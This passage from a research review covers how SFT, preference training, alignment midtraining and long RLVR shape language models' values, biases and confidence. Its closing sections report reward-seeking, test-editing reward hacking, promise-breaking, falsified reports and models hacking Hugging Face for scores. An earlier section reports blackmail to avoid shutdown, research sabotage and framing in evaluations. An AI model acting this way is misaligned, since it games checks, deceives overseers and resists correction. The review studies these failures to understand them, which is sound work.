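Findings that SFT sets a model's values can be misleading when another model wrote the SFT answers. In the earlier example of two jokes, raters had a 60% preference for the first joke, and after RLHF the model told it 98% of the time. If a developer uses that model's jokes as SFT data for a new base model, the new model will also learn to tell the first joke about 98% of the time. Measuring each stage of the new model's training would trace this habit to SFT rather than preference training, although the habit began with the raters' choices.

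Both SFT datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used could have passed on preferences in this way. OpenAI had used human feedback to train text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's answers, and GPT-3.5, which produced the refusals in WildChat. The experiments show that SFT gave the Llama and Qwen models these stances, but not whether GPT-3.5 learned to refuse from the example answers it was trained on or from raters who preferred refusals.

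Anthropic has used this kind of transfer deliberately. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on conversations in which users ask for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic chose Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour the training was meant to prevent. SFT on the rewritten answers reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step, in tests that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

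Kutasov and colleagues also found that the content of SFT answers can make a large difference. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the tests, but this only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they had the model write the answers under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of conversations, but in the second it usually explained why.

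None of these studies traces a value from human raters through one model to a second. A direct test would train two copies of a model on opposite preference data, have both answer the same prompts, and then train a new copy of a base model on each set of answers. If the new models differed in the same way as the first two, SFT would have passed on the effect of the earlier preference training.

### What the base model contributes

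In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured how much pretraining contributes to a model's cognitive biases by swapping SFT datasets between base models. They studied 32 of these biases, which are systematic errors of judgement rather than values in the usual sense. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate to some purpose, once directly and once after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

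The researchers trained two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, on each other's SFT data as well as their own, three times for each combination. The resulting models had more similar biases when they shared a base model than when they shared SFT data. The silhouette score, used earlier to measure how well texts group by emotion, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by SFT data, and 0.014 for random groups. On average, models with different base models were 12% farther apart than models with the same one, while models with different SFT data were 4% farther apart than models with the same data.

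The base model mattered more, but the groups still overlapped heavily. The experiment's design also favoured the base model. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, and the researchers used LoRA, which may have limited what SFT could change. However, they found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that others had trained on swapped datasets without LoRA.

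Pretraining and SFT can interact to produce a bias, such as letting a conclusion's believability affect the judgement of a valid argument. Both base models scored close to zero on this bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After each developer's own SFT, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the SFT datasets, most models kept the direction associated with their base model. SFT was needed to bring out the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction.

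This seems to conflict with the results on political stances, where the SFT data had a large effect. The difference may be because the SFT data contained many answers about immigration and abortion that the models could imitate directly, but probably few that showed how to respond to an irrelevant number or a believable conclusion. When the examples don't show how a model should behave, its behavior may depend more on pretraining.

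Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied something closer to an everyday value, the balance between honesty and kindness. In their test, someone asks what a speaker thought of a cake, poem or presentation. The model knows how many stars the speaker would give it and chooses one of eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The researchers fitted the choices with a formula that psychologists developed for polite speech:

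P(reply) ∝ exp(α × (a × information + b × kindness + c × presentation))

Information is how well the reply conveys the true rating, and kindness is how good a rating it implies. Presentation is how clearly the reply shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights a, b and c measure how much each goal matters to the speaker, and α measures how consistently they pick the best reply.

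Suppose that for a one-star cake, "terrible" scores 2 for information and 0 for kindness, while "not amazing" scores 1 and 1.5. If we ignore presentation, weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness give "terrible" a total of 1.4 and "not amazing" a total of 1.15, so the speaker will usually be blunt. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give totals of 0.8 and 1.3, so the speaker will usually be tactful.

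Murthy and colleagues tracked these weights in eight training runs, which combined two starting models, two preference datasets and either DPO or PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, increased the weight on kindness. But models that started from Qwen still put more weight on information and less on presentation than those that started from Llama, whichever dataset or algorithm the researchers used.

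They suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the preference data. Their experiment can't establish this, because both starting models were instruct models, and their developers' post-training could have caused the persistent difference between Qwen and Llama. Some of that difference also disappeared under PPO, which brought all four of its runs to a similar balance between the honesty and kindness that the speaker tries to project. Under DPO, the Qwen models ended up almost entirely on the side of honesty.

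A base model can also influence values through a reward model built on it. Reward models built on Gemma and Llama kept different preferences after training on the same comparisons.

### Documents about values

Some developers try to shape a model's behaviour before SFT through alignment midtraining. They continue pretraining the base model on articles, reports or stories about how it should behave, rather than on conversations. If a model relies on what it learned in pretraining in situations its later training didn't cover, these documents could improve its behaviour there.

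In an Anthropic study, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary SFT. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it did so 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents and stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers think Claude 4 models had blackmailed because their safety training consisted mostly of chats, so when the models acted as agents, they treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

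The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so they reinforced what the model had learned from the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices, and a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that make bad choices. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RLVR for reasoning, with no safety training.

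On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more varied chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, all three had indistinguishable average scores. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject of AI misbehaviour more salient, which would explain why even the bad examples sometimes helped. Anthropic's documents described a specific character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described AIs facing choices in fictional scenarios. The later training also differed. We can't tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

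Later training can remove the effect of documents meant to teach a model values, even if that training is unrelated to those values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

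*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later examples contradict the documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest recent voyages. Another described AIs that maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. After general SFT, they trained each copy on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew with priority under the charter was also the cheapest.

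In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had determined how each copy interpreted the same examples. Baines and colleagues credit *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) with showing this effect first. They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first copy's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

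The documents' influence was stronger than the figure of 2% suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well. Suppose an AI that follows the charter would break it for a cheaper crew 5% of the time, and an AI that seeks profit would choose the cheaper crew 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each conflicting example multiplies the odds of the profit motive by 19, and three of them multiply the odds by almost 7,000. The 8,028 ambiguous examples leave the odds unchanged. Training doesn't carry out this calculation, but the result is less surprising given that the 164 conflicting examples contain all the evidence about which motive to follow. A few badly chosen examples in a developer's large SFT dataset could have the same effect.

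The documents also did little to teach rules that the examples left out. When the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model that had not been trained on the charter. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller when the documents also described these two clauses only in general terms, without demonstrating them. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

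Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence even when the training tasks were ambiguous. In a version of Gemma 4 trained on the charter documents, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task when the model answered without written reasoning.

Conversations with these models gave little sign of what had changed. The GLM copy that followed the charter 13% of the time still discussed and endorsed it about as often as the copy that followed it 90% of the time. When the Gemma model did reason in writing, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

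## Does the picture hold when much more reinforcement learning is used?

Some of the DPO runs described earlier lasted only 29 or 60 steps, on models with a few billion parameters. Leading models get much longer runs of RLVR, in which a program checks each answer. For example, Olmo 3.1 32B Think is Olmo 3 32B Think with about three more weeks of RLVR, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*. The KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point in RLHF, is optional in RLVR. Long runs could therefore change a model in ways that short preference training does not.

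### Can the model solve anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already find. They tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

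1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. RLVR raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to 0.01%.

| Attempts (k) | Base: first | Base: second | Base: average | RLVR: first | RLVR: second | RLVR: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 60% | 0.01% | 30% |
| 8 | 57% | 15% | 36% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
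| 32 | 97% | 48% | 72% | 100% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 100% | 3% | 51% |

The RLVR model is far better with one attempt, but the base model is ahead with 32 because it still has a reasonable chance on both problems.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR version. The base models also gave reasonably high probabilities to the solutions the RLVR models wrote. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

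Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it did so for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case. Guessing probably doesn't explain the GSM8K result, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests.

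The reward formula does not predict this loss of coverage. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the ideal model's odds of answering correctly are exp(1/β) times the base model's on every problem. Its pass@k should therefore be higher for every k, unless the base model's probability of success was zero or one. The loss must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the small number of attempts sampled during training, or the way learning one problem affects others. It may therefore be a fault of current training methods rather than a limit on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might do better.

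### When every attempt fails

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. It then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a correct answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

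Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this with a few worked solutions from a teacher. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it couldn't solve or solved only after many attempts. They then trained it with SFT on the teacher's solutions to 20 such problems, followed by GRPO, and ran this cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the starting models on average, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below.

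A few dozen worked solutions could hardly have covered the test problems, so the models must have learned something more general. But the teacher may have supplied the new methods, and reinforcement learning may have made the models use them more reliably. The result therefore shows that a pipeline containing RLVR can extend what a model can solve, but not that RLVR can do so alone. As evidence that it can, Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems models could solve.

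On long tasks, it is harder to tell whether training gave a model new solutions or made existing ones more likely. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. Its pass@256 rises from almost zero to almost 100%, although it has learned no new kind of step.

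*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) describes a different sign that RLVR sometimes does more than select behaviour the base model already has. Models trained with RLVR increasingly use odd or seemingly nonsensical language in their written reasoning. In Koller's experiments, this happened specifically when the training tasks required behaviour that researchers could not draw out of the base model. RLVR leaves room for this drift because it scores only the result, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce the wording of its examples. Koller proves that the drift can be unlimited under RLVR and that limiting it also limits the expected reward. Developers may therefore have to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable on the tasks where reinforcement learning adds the most.

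### Scoring the reasoning

Wen and colleagues replied to the pass@k argument by counting an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer were right. Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly 5% of the time, but only a fifth of those answers have sound reasoning. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts is 81% if we count answers alone and 28% if we also require sound reasoning. Cai and colleagues report that RLVR looks better in studies using such measures, because RLVR can encourage correct reasoning that isn't detected by counting right answers.

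This measure is useful if the written reasoning produces the answer, but it doesn't always, so sound reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured how much the reasoning of Qwen2.5 models affected their answers, and whether a separate checker could reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. RLVR made the models more accurate but did not reliably improve either measure. A small amount of SFT beforehand helped, as did adding both measures to the reward.

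Higher accuracy can also come from a shortcut. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* tested RLVR on two problems that each have a single best solution. One was choosing activities for a schedule, and the other was finding the longest increasing run of numbers in a sequence when the run can skip numbers. Scores improved, but often because RLVR had reinforced superficial rules of thumb. So a model may learn something from RLVR without learning the kind of reasoning its developers wanted.

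RLVR can also improve a model after very little pretraining. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to a model that had seen only 4 billion tokens, compared with trillions for a normal base model. The model's one-attempt score on GSM8K rose from about 2% to 18%, though that rise could still come from making solutions the model could already produce more likely.

The leading models of 2026 can solve research problems in mathematics and complete long software projects, so any limit set by pretraining must be high. It's unclear which stage of training gave them these abilities, because developers have changed model size, pretraining data, example answers and reinforcement learning together, and the published comparisons of pass@k mostly cover much smaller models.

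### More confident mistakes

Post-training can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Confident errors made up 0.2% of the answers from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.7% of those from Meta's instruct version.

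They also measured confident errors in Tülu 3, which other developers made from the same base model. The rate rose from 1.16% after SFT to 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR, so RLVR added less than DPO. Tülu 3's RLVR stage was short by current standards, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not how large it would become in a long run.

Rewarding correct answers encourages overconfidence. Suppose the evidence favours one of two answers by 60% to 40%. If a model chooses between them in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time and earns more reward. Training therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 100%, although its chance of being correct is still 60%. The token probability then reflects which answer earns the most reward rather than how strong the evidence is.

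This could happen even if the network still represented its uncertainty. A different reward could discourage such guesses. If a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −2, guessing in this example would earn −0.2 on average, so the model would score higher by answering "I don't know".

How researchers ask the questions also matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues gave some instruct models the same plain prompts they gave the base models, without the usual chat markers. The table shows the number of confident errors.

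| Model | Base, plain prompt | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They attribute most of the rise to changes in the models' parameters, but the counts don't support this for Llama 3 or Qwen3. With plain prompts, the instruct version of Llama 3 made 90 more confident errors than its base model, which is only 15% of the increase of 619 in the chat format. The share was 34% for Qwen3 and 51% for Mistral.

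Some of the effect of the chat format may come from the length of the answers. If a model answers with only a name, a single token with probability 0.70, the answer doesn't count as confident. If it puts the same name in a sentence with nine other tokens, each with probability 0.99, the geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 0.956 and the answer does count. The same problem could affect the comparison between Tülu 3's training stages if its answers became longer or more formulaic.

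*The Alignment Paradox* attributes part of the rise to the DPO loss, which always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Huang and colleagues capped the gap to test this. After one pass through the preference data, the cap reduced Mistral 7B's confident errors by 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, it reduced them by 35%, from 2,409 to 1,559. The lack of a cap therefore seems to matter mainly when training repeats the same comparisons many times.

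### Changes across the network

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared the connections inside models before and after reinforcement learning. It used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if researchers replaced the signal between two components. This approximates activation patching, but is fast enough to apply to thousands of connections at once.

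The study measured how widely activity spreads partly with entropy. When four connections carry 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the total signal, the entropy is 0.94, and it rises to 1.39 when each carries 25%. Across several model families, PPO and GRPO made the signals stronger and more widely spread, but DPO did not do so consistently.

The study suggests that more varied and redundant pathways may explain why reinforcement learning helps models generalise in mathematics. It doesn't establish this, because the same training could improve mathematics and spread activity across more pathways without one causing the other. The contrast with DPO may also depend on the data, since the tests used mathematics problems and a model trained mainly on preferences about conversations would be less likely to change how it handles them.

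This result may be compatible with the finding by Li, Agrawal and colleagues that the effective rank of Tülu 3.1's activations fell during RLVR. Effective rank describes how activations vary across texts, while the entropy here describes how a signal spreads across connections. A network could use more connections to produce a narrower range of activations. Neither measure shows whether RLVR created new concepts. In crosscoder experiments, Shi, Han and colleagues found few features specific to the models trained with RLVR.

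### Does reward become the goal?

A model rewarded for honest answers might come to value honesty, or it might value whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty. Google DeepMind found that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like finished ones on safety tests, but the two groups could still have had different aims.

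In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. In GRPO, for example, the reward only sets the size and direction of each parameter update, and the model doesn't observe the reward while writing. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded answer. If a model solved a programming problem by thinking about the problem, training strengthens that way of thinking. In one game experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and neither the coin nor the reward became its goal.

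The opposing argument is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every task. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, and in 50 of them a solution can pass the tests without doing what the user asked. A model that aims to satisfy the user and one that aims to pass the tests may do equally well on the other 950. On those 50, the second model can get more reward by taking the easier route. If a model sometimes thinks about its grader before receiving a reward, training will strengthen that habit through the process Turner described.

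The two arguments therefore make different assumptions about what a model thinks about during training. The coin-collecting agent had no concept of a grader, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and may recognise that it is in a training task. One reply to *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* takes the middle position that OpenAI's o3 probably would not seize control of its own reward if it could, but that reinforcement learning is likely to make sufficiently capable models at least partly concerned with whatever training favours.

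Reward-seeking in this sense differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that seeks reward without hacking. It notices that it could write code to fake a test result, but solves the problem properly because it expects a grader to catch the fake. A boat-racing agent that went round in circles to collect points, on the other hand, was hacking its reward without any concept of reward. Meinke believes that current models are generally reward-seeking, and points to models that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in pursuit of a high score. Training had presumably never rewarded that action, so the models must have generalised from something broader.

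### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Apollo Research and OpenAI designed a test that separates the two aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught copies of a model different things about what its grader rewards, then checked whether each copy's behaviour changed to match what it had been taught.

A simple version would teach the model that its grader prefers one style of code and see whether it adopts that style. But a model that wanted to please users might assume that they like the same style. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks around text in a program and that users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Both styles work equally well in Python, so neither copy had a practical reason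 to prefer one. The measure is

grader gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate in the second

If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use double quotes more often and the gap will be positive. If it follows users, the gap will be negative.

Each copy learned these preferences through SFT on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. Half were about the grader and half about the other party. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. Putting the same information in the prompt would have been easier, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the users' style.

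The researchers repeated the test with two other choices of coding style. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, and also set these three against each other. They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each trained to please a particular party. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

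Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to four versions of o3 saved during a long reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap increased during the run against all three opponents. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed much less. The increase in the grader gap was clearest on short Python tasks and less certain on some longer ones.

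In another experiment, the model had a reason to be dishonest. It had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
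|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it had not become dishonest in general, but its honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

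Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used RLVR to produce two models that edited the tests to pass them. On one choice of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the cheats these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned to give more weight to graders' preferences in general. This may be part of why reward hacking can lead to other bad behaviour.

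One alternative explanation for the o3 result is that later versions learned better from the documents. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out. If a model slightly favoured the grader from the start and had no preference among the others, better recall would widen only the gaps involving the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor several other explanations adequately accounted for the results. They acknowledge that the evidence comes from a single training run.

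The test shows that the model uses its beliefs about the grader, in the relevant sense that they affect what it does. It doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't refute Turner, because reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing habit of thinking about graders, which Turner's account allows. It does count against any assumption that rewarding good behaviour will make a model value that behaviour.

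Reading the model's reasoning would have been a poor substitute for this test. On prompts designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 both mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, cites evidence from Anthropic that models can consider graders without writing about them. A monitor that reads activations detected this in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

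### No such effect in Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), a researcher writing as vigji reported trying to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3. The researcher compared versions of the model from before and after RLVR and found no such effect.

The two models' training may explain the difference. The o3 run was aimed at improving abilities, and it may have contained more tasks in which satisfying the grader differed from doing what the user wanted. If Olmo's graders mostly rewarded what its developers intended, a model that tried to work out what the grader rewarded would have gained little extra reward. Olmo 3 also went through SFT and DPO before RLVR, which may have given it habits that RLVR didn't undo. A less capable model may also not have a clear enough idea of its grader to act on.

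Alternatively, the test may have missed reward-seeking that was there. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and their models sometimes failed to use what they had learned in more complex tasks. They warn that if the method finds nothing in a new model, the set-up may be at fault. The result from Olmo would be more convincing if the same documents produced a large grader gap in a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader.

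Longer RLVR does change Olmo in a related way. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, increased greatly with SFT, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RLVR. The three additional weeks of RLVR that produced Olmo 3.1 roughly doubled the rate, whereas a researcher who had looked only at preference training (DPO) would have expected it to fall.

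A model can recognise a test without seeking a high score, so this doesn't contradict the result on reward-seeking. Running the belief experiment on versions of Olmo 3.1 from those extra weeks would show whether the model also starts to adjust its behaviour to the grader as it recognises tests more often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain why o3 changed and Olmo apparently did not.
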